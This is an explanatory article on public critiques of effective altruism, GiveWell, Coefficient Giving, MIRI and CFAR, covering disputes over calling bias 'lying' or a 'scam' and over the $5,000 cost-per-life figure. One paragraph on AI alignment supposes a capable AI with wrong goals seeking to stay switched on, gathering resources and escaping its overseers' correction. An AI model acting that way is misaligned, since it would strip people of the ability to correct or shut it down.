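# Critiques of effective altruism, MIRI and CFAR, and how the rationalist community received them

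## Who are the critics, and what are they criticising?

Effective altruism (EA), named around 2011, is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and who give money or choose careers accordingly. Much of its moral outlook comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued that we have much the same duty to save a distant child from a preventable disease as to wade into a pond to save a drowning one. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009. Many of its members live in Berkeley, California. The two groups overlap in members and donors, and people in both fear that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

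Since 2012, a handful of people who worked in or close to these circles have publicly argued that the leading organisations are mistaken, that they mislead their supporters or, in the harshest critiques, that they are scams. They mainly criticise the charity evaluator GiveWell, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and two Berkeley nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

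### GiveWell and the Moskovitz fortune

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former colleagues at a hedge fund, started GiveWell in 2007. Its staff estimate what it costs a charity to achieve a result, such as saving a life, and recommend the few charities that do best. Their work interested Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who had set up a foundation called Good Ventures and wanted to know where its money would do the most good. According to GiveWell (2017), Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy became an independent organisation in June 2017 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

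GiveWell and Coefficient Giving kept strong ties after they separated. Tuna chairs Coefficient Giving and sits on GiveWell's board, and Hassenfeld, GiveWell's chief executive, sits on Coefficient Giving's board of managers. Much of Coefficient Giving's global health money goes to organisations that GiveWell recommends. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures also pay up to 20 per cent of GiveWell's operating expenses. These ties matter for one of the critiques, which is about why such a rich and closely connected funder did not simply pay for everything GiveWell recommended.

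The couple's money also supports causes other than health. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped them give over $4 billion and has supported AI safety since 2015. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the effective altruism community among the causes they support. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder of EA causes, so effective altruists who criticise it are often criticising the organisation that funds their own salary or a friend's.

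### MIRI, CFAR and LessWrong

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and it still had that name when Karnofsky criticised it in 2012. According to MIRI (2025), its main work until about 2022 was technical research aimed at making it possible to build smarter-than-human AI without disaster. Its leaders then lost hope that such research would arrive in time. In a 2024 strategy post, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the field would move fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI now spends most of its effort warning the public and lobbying for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development.

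CFAR started in 2012. Anna Salamon, who led it for much of its first period, had begun working on AI risk in 2008, when by her estimate about twenty people were doing the work of five full-time staff. She took up CFAR at Yudkowsky's suggestion. Its main product is a residential workshop of four and a half days, with classes on techniques for thinking and planning and long conversations into the evening. About 1,900 people have attended a programme at least that long. In her late-2025 fundraising post for CFAR, Salamon recalls that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help with the danger in other ways. Many workshop guests were also effective altruists, who balked less at the $3,900 fee because they counted it as an EA expense.

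LessWrong is part of the same group of organisations. The team that revived the forum after a slack period worked under CFAR before forming its own nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, according to Lightcone's fundraising appeal. Open Philanthropy's page for *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* lists two grants totalling $2.96 million over two years, most of it for LessWrong, with $370,000 as an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Several of the critiques appeared on LessWrong, so critics of the community were often writing on a site that the community's own members ran and its largest funder helped pay for.

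Moskovitz's money has also gone to MIRI. No good public total is to hand for the earlier years. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, an entry in an online database, puts Open Philanthropy's grants at about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, but the site's own check marked the record as unverifiable. The later gift is better documented, since MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) thanks Moskovitz for $10 million, more than MIRI spent in all of 2025.

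### The worry about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. They cannot reliably tell from those numbers what the system will aim at in situations unlike its training, and it might score well while pursuing something its makers never wanted. Staying switched on and gathering resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable planner with the wrong goal would tend to seek both. If it were more capable than its overseers, they might be unable to correct it after noticing the mistake. People who accept this reasoning differ widely over how likely the disaster is. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares take the extreme position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone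 Dies*, arguing that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Coefficient Giving is milder, describing "unprecedented risks" alongside enormous promise. Some people inside AI companies share the fear. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported the departure of Jacob Coxon, who accused the companies of racing towards a self-improving superintelligence.

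This reasoning does not depend on whether MIRI spent its donations well or CFAR treated its guests well. Most of the critiques concern the organisations' conduct, so a reader can accept many of them and still worry about AI.

### The critics

Karnofsky wrote as an outsider to MIRI. He was running GiveWell in 2012 when he examined the Singularity Institute much as he would have any other charity asking for money. His later career complicates his place among the critics, because he led Open Philanthropy while it became a major funder of AI safety, including MIRI. He left in April 2024 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and has since joined the AI company Anthropic.

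Sarah Constantin, a mathematician by training and a member of the rationalist community, complained about honesty among effective altruists, many of whom she knew.

Benjamin Hoffman has written the most about effective altruism as a whole. He worked for about a year at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, before the two separated, and wrote up some of their research. In *Totalitarian ethical systems*, a published conversation with a friend, he calls himself "strongly aligned" with what effective altruists say they are trying to do. But he doesn't think the movement and its methods are a good way to achieve it, so he no longer feels comfortable with the label. He compares himself to a communist living under Brezhnev who was never a Leninist. An answer to his criticism therefore has to show that the movement serves its goals, since defending the goals themselves does little to address it.

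Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. She has written about the beliefs that prevailed there, particularly that powerful AI would come soon, and about how working there affected her and people she knew.

Michael Vassar ran the Singularity Institute until shortly before Karnofsky's critique. He has published far less than the others, and his influence has come mainly through conversation. In her post for CFAR, Salamon credits him with teaching her and many others a good deal about rationality from 2008 on. She says he also played a part in the change of mind that led her to rethink CFAR in 2020. She would not feel good about having him at an introductory workshop, she writes, but might well invite him to a reunion of former guests.

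Constantin, Hoffman, Taylor and Vassar moved in the same social circle and discussed these subjects with one another. This gave them access to things an outside journalist would have missed, but their agreement therefore carries less weight than agreement among four strangers would.

Some of CFAR's critics have worked there, including Salamon and Duncan Sabien. Sabien was its longtime curriculum director and wrote its handbook. He left in 2019 and has since advised people to stay away from the revived workshops.

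### The main critiques by date

- May 2012: Karnofsky posts *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on LessWrong, a case against donating to the organisation.
- January 2017: Constantin publishes *EA Has a Lying Problem*, on how effective altruists talk about honesty.
- 2017: Hoffman publishes *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, on the advice GiveWell gave to Good Ventures, and *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, on how the movement earns trust.
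- 2019: Hoffman returns to the cost of saving a life in *A drowning child is hard to find*.
- July 2019: Taylor publishes *The AI Timelines Scam*, on predictions that powerful AI is near.
- October 2021: Taylor describes her time in Berkeley in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*.
- 2022: Salamon offers her own explanation of CFAR's shortcomings in *My low-quality thoughts on why CFAR didn't get farther*.
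- 2025: Sabien objects to CFAR's return in the comments under its announcement, and Salamon sets out in December what she now thinks was wrong with the old workshops.

Most of these are blog posts and forum comments. Their authors argue from published documents in some cases and from memory in others.

### Where the organisations stand in late 2026

All of the organisations still exist, and the charity side has grown a great deal. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell raised $616 million from donors in the year to January 2026, its highest total so far and 49 per cent more than the year before, and directed $427 million to programmes. It expects its grants for 2026 to approach or pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving has set aside $175 million of its own for GiveWell's recommendations this year. When Coefficient Giving's previous commitment was announced in 2023, GiveWell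 did not expect the support to continue past 2025.

Coefficient Giving now advises other rich donors as well as Moskovitz and Tuna. It directed more than $100 million from outside donors in 2024 and had more than doubled that before the end of 2025. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* counts over seventy organisations that evaluate charities or raise money along EA lines, most of them with fewer than five full-time staff.

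MIRI is small by comparison but financially secure. It spent about $7.1 million in 2025, and its median budget projection for 2026 was $8 million. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised about $3.4 million of its $6 million goal. That total included a $1.6 million matching grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker in the same field. Moskovitz's gift and another $2.9 million from an anonymous donor came soon afterwards. MIRI estimates that the new money roughly tripled its reserves.

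Most of that money now pays for work other than the research the early critics assessed. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduces a daily news service on AI and mentions six new papers by its governance team, whose other work includes a sample treaty for a global halt. MIRI still supports a small amount of in-house technical alignment research. In autumn 2026 it was still publishing memos, including a collection of Chinese government statements on AI governance.

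CFAR changed the most. It stopped its regular workshops in 2020 and stayed quiet for about five years. When it announced its return in 2025, it asked people to call it "A Center for Applied Rationality", to avoid presenting itself as the one proper home of the subject. Its staff are all very part-time, and guests pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, with financial aid for some. It ran two workshops in late 2025 and early 2026 and scheduled another near San Francisco for 30 September to 4 October 2026.

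CFAR's finances are the least certain of the group. Salamon no longer asks for money on the ground that CFAR will help with AI risk, which was why most of its donors used to give, and she concedes that nobody has yet shown the new model can cover its costs. If it cannot, she plans to close CFAR rather than return to the old model. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, also depends on appeals to readers and donors. Its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page shows about $1.46 million raised towards a goal of $2 million.

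## What do the critics mean by "scam", "lie" and "fraud"?

Taylor used "scam" in a title, and Constantin used "lying" in one of hers. Hoffman has compared effective altruism to a Ponzi scheme, in which an operator pays early investors with later investors' money. Many people took these words to mean that somebody had knowingly deceived the public. Taylor and Hoffman usually meant something broader, and much of the quarrel that followed was about whether it was fair to use such strong words that way.

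### Four charges that the words can carry

The plainest charge is deliberate deception, in which someone says what she doesn't believe so that others will believe it. This is close to the most widely accepted definition of a lie, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* notes that no definition is universally accepted. A critic who makes this charge has to show what the speaker believed at the time, for example with an internal email that contradicts her public statement or an account from a colleague who heard her admit the truth.

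A speaker can also be recklessly indifferent to the truth. She doesn't know that her claim is false, but she makes it knowing that it may well be, or without caring whether it is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such careless talk "bullshit" and distinguished it from lying. To show recklessness, the critic needs evidence that the speaker was warned. If a colleague wrote to her that the figures looked wrong and she published them without checking, the critic doesn't have to prove what she believed.

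Some organisations reward false claims even though nobody in them decides to lie. Suppose a charity tries out twenty appeals, keeps the one that raises the most money and promotes whoever wrote it. If exaggeration brings in donations, the appeals will become more exaggerated over the years, even if the writers believe every word. To support this charge, a critic needs evidence about what the organisation rewards, what happens to staff who bring bad news, and whether its mistakes tend to make it look better. If honest mistakes were equally likely to make the charity look better or worse, ten in a row would all make it look better only about once in a thousand times. But a critic who looks only for flattering mistakes will find only those, so the count has to include unflattering ones too.

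The mildest charge is honest but biased reasoning. The speaker looked at the evidence and reported what she concluded, but her hopes or her friends' opinions biased the conclusion. Nearly everyone reasons this way about some subject. To show it, a critic has to reach a better-supported answer from the same evidence, or show that the speaker holds unwelcome evidence to a stricter standard.

"Fraud" has the most definite legal meaning of the three words. It covers more than deliberate lies, but it does not cover honest bias. US Justice Department guidance says that prosecutors can prove fraudulent intent by showing that someone made a claim with reckless indifference to whether it was true.

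### The argument under Taylor's post

Taylor's 2019 post argued that people in and around AI gain money and attention by predicting that powerful AI is near. Near the top, she quoted the writer Nassim Taleb: "If you see fraud and do not say fraud, you are a fraud." One commenter objected that the slogan leaves out intent, which is part of what makes something fraud.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, made the main objection. He was wary of using "lie" or "scam" for "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". He asked Taylor to imagine him calling her a liar who was trying to scam her readers, then retreating to the claim that she, like everyone, probably had some bias. He expected her to be offended, and he thought her post made the same switch.

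Alexander also thought her method could make almost any group look like a scam. A writer could list the reasons people lean towards the Democratic Party, such as family and advertising, and call the party a scam without mentioning that similar reasons lead people to support the Republicans. If a critic could write an equally convincing essay about any group, honest or not, the essay gives readers no reason to change their minds about this one. He suggested a proper comparison instead, such as a survey asking AI researchers which opinions they would feel uncomfortable voicing.

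He widened the argument that same month in Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019). A liberal could dismiss him as a well-off straight white man, he wrote, and a conservative could dismiss him as a college-educated atheist Jewish psychiatrist from the San Francisco Bay Area. He allowed that it is fair to point out a bias if the fact is news to the listener (for example, that a drug's maker ran the favorable study of it), if someone has measured the bias, or if a less biased source is available. By that standard, it is fair to tell a donor that GiveWell and one of its main funders share board members.

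Taylor replied that she did not know how conscious the Ponzi schemer Bernie Madoff was of lying to people, but she did know that he ran a pyramid scheme. She argued that such a scheme works the same way no matter how conscious anyone is, and that it often works by keeping things unconscious.

Madoff was a poor example, because he faked trading records for years and told a court in 2009 that he had known he was committing a crime. Another commenter suggested Charles Ponzi as a better one. Ponzi had a plausible idea for profiting from price differences, and by the time he learned that costs made it unworkable, he may have been desperately persuading himself that he could still repay everyone. Taylor is still right that an investor can recognise a Ponzi scheme by where the money comes from, without knowing what anyone is thinking. But "scam" normally also implies something about the person in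 charge, which an investor can't establish from the flow of money.

Taylor answered the charge that her method could convict anyone by saying that courts still hear cases even though lawyers can argue for anything, and that some cases turn out to be stronger than others. She said she could not have written an equally convincing essay about biases in favour of distant dates without lying. This is a reasonable answer, but it means her argument depends on her evidence about AI forecasts, and calling the forecasts a scam adds nothing to that evidence.

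Other commenters argued about how the wording affects readers. Some worried that a phrase beginning with "honest" sounds like an endorsement, so that readers accept the claim when they should think it through. One replied that the full phrase, which mentions bias, was a much better invitation to think, whereas "scam" raised the suspicion that the accuser was the one doing the tricking. Another asked whether people who disliked Taylor's title also disliked Yudkowsky's essay "The Two-Party Swindle". One commenter said that title made them uncomfortable in a similar way, but less so, partly because the case for calling party politics a swindle seemed more solid. These were personal reactions, and nobody tested whether a wider group shared them.

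### Should "lie" cover self-deception?

Alexander later argued in another blog post that people should use "lie" only for statements the speaker knows to be false. If the word also covered bad cases of bias, he expected people to draw the line wherever it suited them, calling their opponents liars while excusing their friends' bias as an ordinary human failing.

Zack Davis, who also writes on LessWrong, replied that people can reverse the trick and pass off real lies as ordinary failings. He quoted Ruby Bloom, who had worked at a company where staff told clients the product already had features it lacked. Bloom thought these colleagues also lied to themselves, so that the thought "I'm lying" never came up. Davis added, crediting Hoffman, that Alexander had himself once called a politician's misused statistic a lie, even though Alexander could not have known whether the politician had noticed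 the mistake.

Alexander answered that there are three situations to describe (intentional deception, unintentional deception and complete honesty) but only two short labels, "lie" and "not a lie". He put unintentional deception under "not a lie" because most people talk that way and any other usage invites misunderstanding. Malle and Nelson (2003), in *Mens rea*, take a similar view of the law. They argue that if people already have a clear everyday idea of intention and a court asks them to apply a slightly different one, the two ideas interfere with each other and the decisions become unreliable. Taylor did not accept that ordinary usage settles the question, though she agreed that it is important in some places, such as popular news articles. A title on a public website is more like a headline than a remark in a seminar, so Alexander has the stronger argument on this point.

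Taylor's best argument was that a community that blames only conscious lies rewards people who can conveniently forget things or avoid examining themselves. She imagined a seller who had enough information to know that his medicine didn't work but told the judge he was never conscious of it, a defense no serious court would accept.

Wei Dai, another commenter, accepted that unconscious deception deserves some blame but gave reasons for treating conscious deception more harshly. A deliberate liar can put more planning into the lie, and may need firmer treatment than someone who would stop after a quiet word. Deliberate lies also tend to be harder to detect. Anyone who punishes unconscious deception will also end up punishing people who just made a mistake. Taylor agreed about the planning, but thought people who deceive themselves rarely stop after a quiet word, because being honest with oneself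 takes work. She also thought self-deceivers are harder to catch, because they don't look nervous.

### Hoffman on unconscious intent

Taylor described her view as essentially the one Hoffman had published in 2017 in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, a reply to Soares of MIRI. Soares had written that people in small, high-trust communities almost always mean well by their own standards. He argued that everyone benefits from being able to assume this about one another, and that people who attack others' intentions erode that ability.

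Hoffman replied that Soares had left out a class of behaviour between intending harm and causing it by accident. His example was a company that tests different versions of an advertisement, keeps whichever attracts the most customers and never asks why it works. The company ends up saying false things even if nobody there decided to mislead, because nothing in the procedure favours true claims and most possible claims are false. Hoffman concluded that an organisation's honesty is itself a claim that needs evidence. He was unimpressed when people assured him that their organisation had never held a secret meeting and decided to lie, since anyone can read what it publishes and see whether it misleads.

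The advertising example proves a little less than Hoffman wanted. The people who write the advertisements usually start from things they believe, and some customers notice a false claim and leave. So although the procedure gives no protection against falsehood, the winning advertisement may still be true, and someone has to check. Similarly, a charity's incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check its figures, but it doesn't prove that the charity exaggerated. A charity that proves nobody planned to deceive, in turn, has answered only the charge of deliberate deception.

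Alexander Gordon-Brown objected in the comments that bad intent is a feeling by definition, and that people need a word for deliberate deceit, such as when a partner cheats and covers it up or an insurance salesman sells people what he knows they don't need. He called it a basic rhetorical trick to apply a word with strong connotations to something milder, though he didn't think Hoffman had meant it as one.

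Hoffman's usage still leaves some difference between a liar and a person who is wrong. Removing it entirely would be a serious fault. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling*, one commenter asked about sincere Christian missionaries. The reply was that a missionary who offers what he takes to be the best evidence is making an error in good faith, but one who tells simplified Bible stories, and raises the problem of evil only after his listeners have become attached to God, is not acting in good faith. So Hoffman's view can still excuse honest mistakes. It blurs the distinction between people who mislead others knowingly and people who do so without admitting it to themselves, and Gordon-Brown was right that listeners care about that distinction as well.

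A commenter who had practised criminal law offered a finer scale. *When Does Knowledge Become Intent?* explains that the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, recognises four culpable states of mind: acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. A reckless person ignores a risk she knows about, while a negligent one misses a risk she should have noticed. Hoffman partly regretted having accepted a single scale from good faith to bad, and said it was more natural to speak of degrees and kinds. But he held that public standards have to be about conduct, because people often deceive themselves. He also wished that everyone would "chill out" about accusations of bad faith, since most people are a little dishonest. His vocabulary would be less harmful if people did, but he cannot make that happen by using the words as if they already had.

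On LessWrong, another commenter pointed out that accusations of bad faith are tempting because people can make them on very little evidence, and asked whether Hoffman had met the standard of evidence he demanded. The reply was "Nope! Good point."

Soares later moved some way towards Hoffman's view. In *Enemies vs Malefactors* (2023) he wrote that harmful people often lack explicit malice, and that communities should defend themselves anyway by paying more attention to patterns of harm than to intent. One of his examples was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor whose exchange had collapsed a few months earlier. A community can follow this advice without deciding whether to call anyone a liar. Others have gone further by dropping intent from the definition of a lie. *on lies and liars* counts any communication as a lie if it predictably leaves people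 more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes.

### A charity director who doesn't look

A hypothetical charity gives villages water filters, most of which break within a year. Its director tells donors that the filters protect 40,000 families, and she believes it. Each year her field staff visit a sample of homes and send her a file recording how many filters still work. She reads the staff's letters and enjoys their photographs, but she has never opened the file.

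She is not lying in Alexander's sense of the word, because she believes what she says. If a critic called her a liar, donors might reasonably but wrongly suspect that she had faked the photographs as well. But calling her biased like everybody else is far too gentle, because the answer was in her inbox and would have taken her an hour to read.

Taylor and Hoffman would point out that the donors paid for broken filters whatever she believed. Her ignorance helps the appeal, since she could hardly write so confidently after reading the file. If donors forgive her because she didn't know, the next director will learn not to check. But the word "scam" would mislead the donors about how to fix the problem. A director who knew that the filters were broken might doctor the file before letting anyone see it. This director's charity could improve a great deal if the field staff also sent the file to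 the donors.

A few more facts would settle which charge fits. If the field manager had warned her that the numbers were bad, she was reckless. If she never opens files of any kind, she may only be negligent. If she opens the files from villages where things usually go well and skips the rest, it is hard to believe that she is just busy. If the board sets her pay by the donations she raises and dismissed her predecessor for publishing a bad year, the system is at fault, and a new director would probably behave much the same way.

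She could also lie in the strictest sense without knowing anything about the filters, by telling donors that she has reviewed this year's results when she knows she hasn't. A critic can often prove a lie about checking more easily than a lie about results, because people know whether they looked. If somebody publishes the file and the 40,000 families still appear in her next appeal, she can no longer say that nobody told her.

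## Can a few thousand dollars save a life, and is money what is missing?

For years GiveWell has put the cost of saving a life through its recommended charities at a few thousand dollars. Effective altruists rely heavily on this number because it turns Singer's argument about the drowning child into a request for a specific sum. Hoffman argued that donors must be misreading the number, because if they were right, a few very rich foundations would already have spent the money.

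In a 1997 essay, Singer described telling his students that the price of a shirt or a night out could save a life overseas. They had already agreed that they would save the child in the pond and that distance made no moral difference. He no longer consistently endorses such low prices, but he still makes the argument. In *The Drowning Child Thought Experiment*, the charity evaluator The Life You Can Save says the argument drives its mission.

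The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, publicly claimed that someone on a typical American income who gave a tenth of it to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, would probably save dozens of lives. For example, someone who gives $4,000 a year for forty years gives $160,000, which would save 32 people at $5,000 each.

### Hoffman's argument

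Hoffman's *A drowning child is hard to find*, posted in 2019 and heavily revised in January 2020, begins with a count of the people there are to save. According to the 2017 Global Burden of Disease report, about 10 million people a year die of communicable, maternal, neonatal and nutritional diseases. These are roughly the deaths that GiveWell's life-saving charities try to prevent. Hoffman assumed that charities could prevent all of them for $5,000 each, which was more than GiveWell's estimate at the time. This would cost $50 billion a year, about equal to the Gates Foundation's endowment.

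Hoffman then considered malaria alone. The report put malaria deaths at 619,800 a year, so preventing half of them at $5,000 each would cost $1.55 billion a year. He thought the Gates Foundation could pay that almost indefinitely and Good Ventures for a couple of years.

A foundation that believed the $5,000 figure could therefore test it decisively by paying to prevent nearly all malaria deaths in one country for a year. Such a large and sudden fall in deaths would be easy to notice and would show the true cost of saving a life far more precisely than GiveWell's models do. Good results would also attract other donors. Perhaps charities could prevent only a tenth of malaria deaths at that price, and a change that small might be hard to detect in unreliable statistics. But then the whole funding gap for malaria would be $310 million a year, and Good Ventures could fill it alone.

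Hoffman concluded that either the foundations were hoarding money while millions of people died, or they knew that there were far fewer cheap opportunities to save lives than the publicity implied. In either case, he didn't think small donors should try to fill the gap. A donor who trusts the big foundations could just give them the money, and one who doesn't has little reason to believe the cost per life saved that their advisers publish. He suggested that people instead look after themselves, their friends and their communities, and try projects with concrete benefits.

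### GiveWell's advice to Good Ventures

Hoffman's best evidence came from GiveWell's own *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015), which explained why GiveWell had advised Good Ventures not to give its top charities all the money they could use.

GiveWell was worried about other donors. If Good Ventures filled every gap, GiveWell would have to stop recommending those charities to individuals, who were likely to give them tens of millions of dollars that year and perhaps much more later. It considered three policies:

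- Good Ventures could wait to see what individuals gave and then pay the rest. The charities would get all they needed, but each individual's gift would only save Good Ventures money. GiveWell calls this "funging", from "fungible".
- It could match individual gifts dollar for dollar. That would encourage individuals, but their choices would then decide how much Good Ventures gave and to whom.
- It could commit to a fixed share of the gap whatever anyone else did.

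GiveWell chose the fixed share. It advised Good Ventures to pay for all of the most valuable opportunities, which came to $24.9 million, and to bring its total up to $44.4 million, half of the wider $88.8 million gap.

In explaining the third policy, GiveWell used "fair share" to mean the part of a funding gap that each donor would cover. Hoffman says GiveWell was worried that Good Ventures would save more than its "fair share" of lives. This is a poor paraphrase because it suggests that GiveWell objected to one donor saving too many people, when it wanted to keep other donors giving and had exempted the most urgent needs from the split. Still, GiveWell did complain that a donor who filled every gap would be "putting in a much greater share of the funding than ought to be necessary".

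Hoffman objected more strongly to the consequences. If Good Ventures had filled the gap, GiveWell could no longer have told the public that $3,500 would save a child. Leaving part of the gap open kept that claim true, but more children would die of malaria if other donors didn't step in. His *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* also argued that Good Ventures' fair share was probably more than 80 per cent, rather than half, because it was so much richer than the other donors.

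The split also failed to remove the problem it was meant to solve because, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) pointed out, an unfilled gap can carry over into the next year. Suppose a charity still needs $50 million after Good Ventures has paid its half. If individuals give nothing, Good Ventures pays $25 million the next year. If they give $10 million, the remaining gap is $40 million and Good Ventures pays $20 million. The individuals' $10 million has therefore saved Good Ventures $5 million.

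GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped this policy in 2016, and Good Ventures began setting its budget for the top charities according to its other priorities. Karnofsky explained that Open Philanthropy advised Good Ventures to cap its gifts at $50 million because it expected the last dollar it ever gave away to do more good than a gift to those charities. Hoffman considered this incompatible with the reason given a year earlier. But a funder can want to keep other donors involved and also expect to find better uses for its money, and Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and giving now vs later 2016 update* (2016) repeated the worry about other donors. The new reason was more awkward for fundraising, though, because GiveWell was asking the public to support these charities while its closest partner thought it could do better elsewhere.

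### What the replies changed

Gordon-Brown commented on Hoffman's post to point out a plain error. Hoffman had first written that deaths from these diseases were falling by about 30 per cent a year, but the report gave that figure as the fall over ten years. At 30 per cent a year, the yearly number of deaths would fall by more than 97 per cent in a decade even if donors did nothing more. Hoffman thanked him and corrected the post.

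Gordon-Brown thought the corrected argument still failed because it compared a yearly cost with a foundation's total wealth. Hoffman could equally have used the cost over a decade, which would be $500 billion, far more than any foundation could pay. The Gates Foundation was giving away a few billion dollars a year, and paying $50 billion would have used up nearly all of its endowment in the first year.

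Hoffman replied that a year or so of full funding would do lasting good, because people who don't catch a disease can't pass it on. Other commenters were sceptical, since bed nets wear out in three to five years, people with HIV need drugs every year, and measles cases had jumped by 30 per cent worldwide in 2017 because of gaps in vaccination. Hoffman answered that a jump from a very low level does not bring cases back to their old level. That is true, but it doesn't show that a single year of spending would keep cases low.

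So the $50 billion version of the argument fails. The malaria version is harder to dismiss, because $1.55 billion was only about 3 per cent of the Gates Foundation's endowment, and a foundation can often earn that much on its investments.

The proposed trial might find a high cost per life even if GiveWell was right about the cheap cases. The people whom charities can save most cheaply live in the worst-affected districts of many countries. To prevent nearly every death in one country, a charity would also have to reach the remotest villages and the people who won't sleep under a net. A trial that aimed to halve the deaths in a few badly affected districts would mostly avoid this problem. Hoffman was right to want more measurement, since GiveWell did little at the time to check how its past recommendations had turned out.

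Several readers called Hoffman's choice between hoarding and exaggeration a false dichotomy. Good Ventures might believe the $5,000 figure and still think that other causes do more good or that better opportunities will appear later. It might also hope that leaving part of a funding gap open will attract money from other donors. Any of these would explain its behaviour, so Hoffman's argument doesn't prove that anybody disbelieved the numbers. A small donor also doesn't have to copy a big foundation. She may not want to take the same risks, and she can't pay for ten years of vaccine research by herself.

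Jeff Kaufman, a longtime effective altruist, argued that there would still be plenty to do even if every cheap chance to save a life were gone. For example, giving $1,000 to each of the world's poorest billion people would cost $1 trillion. GiveWell had calculated in 2015 that a dollar should be worth about a hundred times as much to recipients of GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, as to the average American, whose income is about a hundred times what they live on. The calculation assumes that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, which makes the value of an extra dollar proportional to one divided by income.

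Kaufman's reply defends the duty to give, but not the claim Hoffman was attacking, that $5,000 will save a life. It still undermines Hoffman's advice to spend the money closer to home. Somebody who learns that saving a child costs $50,000 rather than $5,000 can save fewer children than she thought, but she may still value saving one more than buying a new car.

### Marginal and average cost

Much of this quarrel came from using one figure for both average and marginal cost. The average cost is all the money spent divided by all the lives saved, while the marginal cost is what it takes to save the next person. When charities start with the cheapest cases, their marginal cost rises as those cases run out.

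In the invented example below, charities could save 200,000 people a year from a disease, but some are much harder to reach than others.

| Cost per life | People they can save at that cost | Money needed for this group | Total spent so far | Average cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20,000 | $100 million | $100 million | $5,000 |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | $300 million | $400 million | $8,000 |
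| $50,000 | 50,000 | $2.5 billion | $2.9 billion | $29,000 |
| $200,000 | 100,000 | $20 billion | $22.9 billion | $114,500 |

Someone who multiplied 200,000 deaths by $5,000 would expect to end the disease for $1 billion a year, but it would take $22.9 billion. Gordon-Brown was making this point when he told Hoffman that harder cases raise the true cost above $50 billion. Hoffman answered that harder cases make the funding gap smaller, because he was counting only the money that charities could spend at about the advertised price, which is $100 million in the table. In 2026 he confirmed that this was what he meant by "funding gap", and he believed GiveWell had meant the public to understand it that way too. Myron Hedderson, the commenter he was answering, had instead understood from GiveWell's material that the best opportunities were limited and that billions of dollars would soon use them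 up.

Both men could be right about the table. A fundraiser can truthfully tell one donor that $5,000 will save a life, but she can't promise that $1 billion will save 200,000. The first claim also becomes doubtful if a large funder is ready to pay for the whole top row. The small donor's $5,000 then frees $5,000 of the large funder's money, and the effect of her donation depends on how the funder uses it. One reader compared this to buying a certificate for a life from Good Ventures, in a comment that Hoffman later added to his post.

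GiveWell uses a similar example in an explanation of its estimates (2021, last updated November 2025). A charity spends its first $1 million where malaria is worst and saves 200 people at $5,000 each. It then spends $2 million in places with less malaria and saves 250 people at $8,000 each. The average is about $6,700 per life saved, but a donor who gives after the first million pays $8,000.

### What GiveWell's figures show now

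GiveWell estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, $4,000 with preventive malaria medicine and $5,500 with bed nets. These figures are averages over grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. Costs vary a good deal between grants. Two grants for malaria medicine in March 2024 had estimated costs of about $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and $6,500 in Togo.

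The estimated cost of saving a life has stayed lower than Hoffman's argument would suggest. By the end of 2024 GiveWell had directed more than $1.45 billion to its current top charities, and it estimates that this money will save about 340,000 people, or one for every $4,300. In 2015 GiveWell was dividing up a funding gap of $88.8 million. It now directs nearly five times as much in a year, and GiveWell (2026) expects the latest year's money to save another 86,000 people. If its estimates are right, charities could use much more money at roughly the advertised price than GiveWell had identified in 2015. However, the estimates come from models, not from a count of people saved.

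A new donor's money probably does less good than the advertised average. GiveWell scores each grant as a multiple of a fixed benchmark for the good a dollar can do. In 2025 it generally considered grants that scored at least 8, and the money it granted averaged about 16, according to GiveWell. If saving a life costs $5,000 at the average, the same amount of good costs about $10,000 at the cut-off. GiveWell says it publishes the average because an estimate for the next dollar would keep changing and might confuse people. It also warns that future grants will probably be less cost-effective. But a donor who sees only the headline figure is likely to assume it is what saving the next life will cost.

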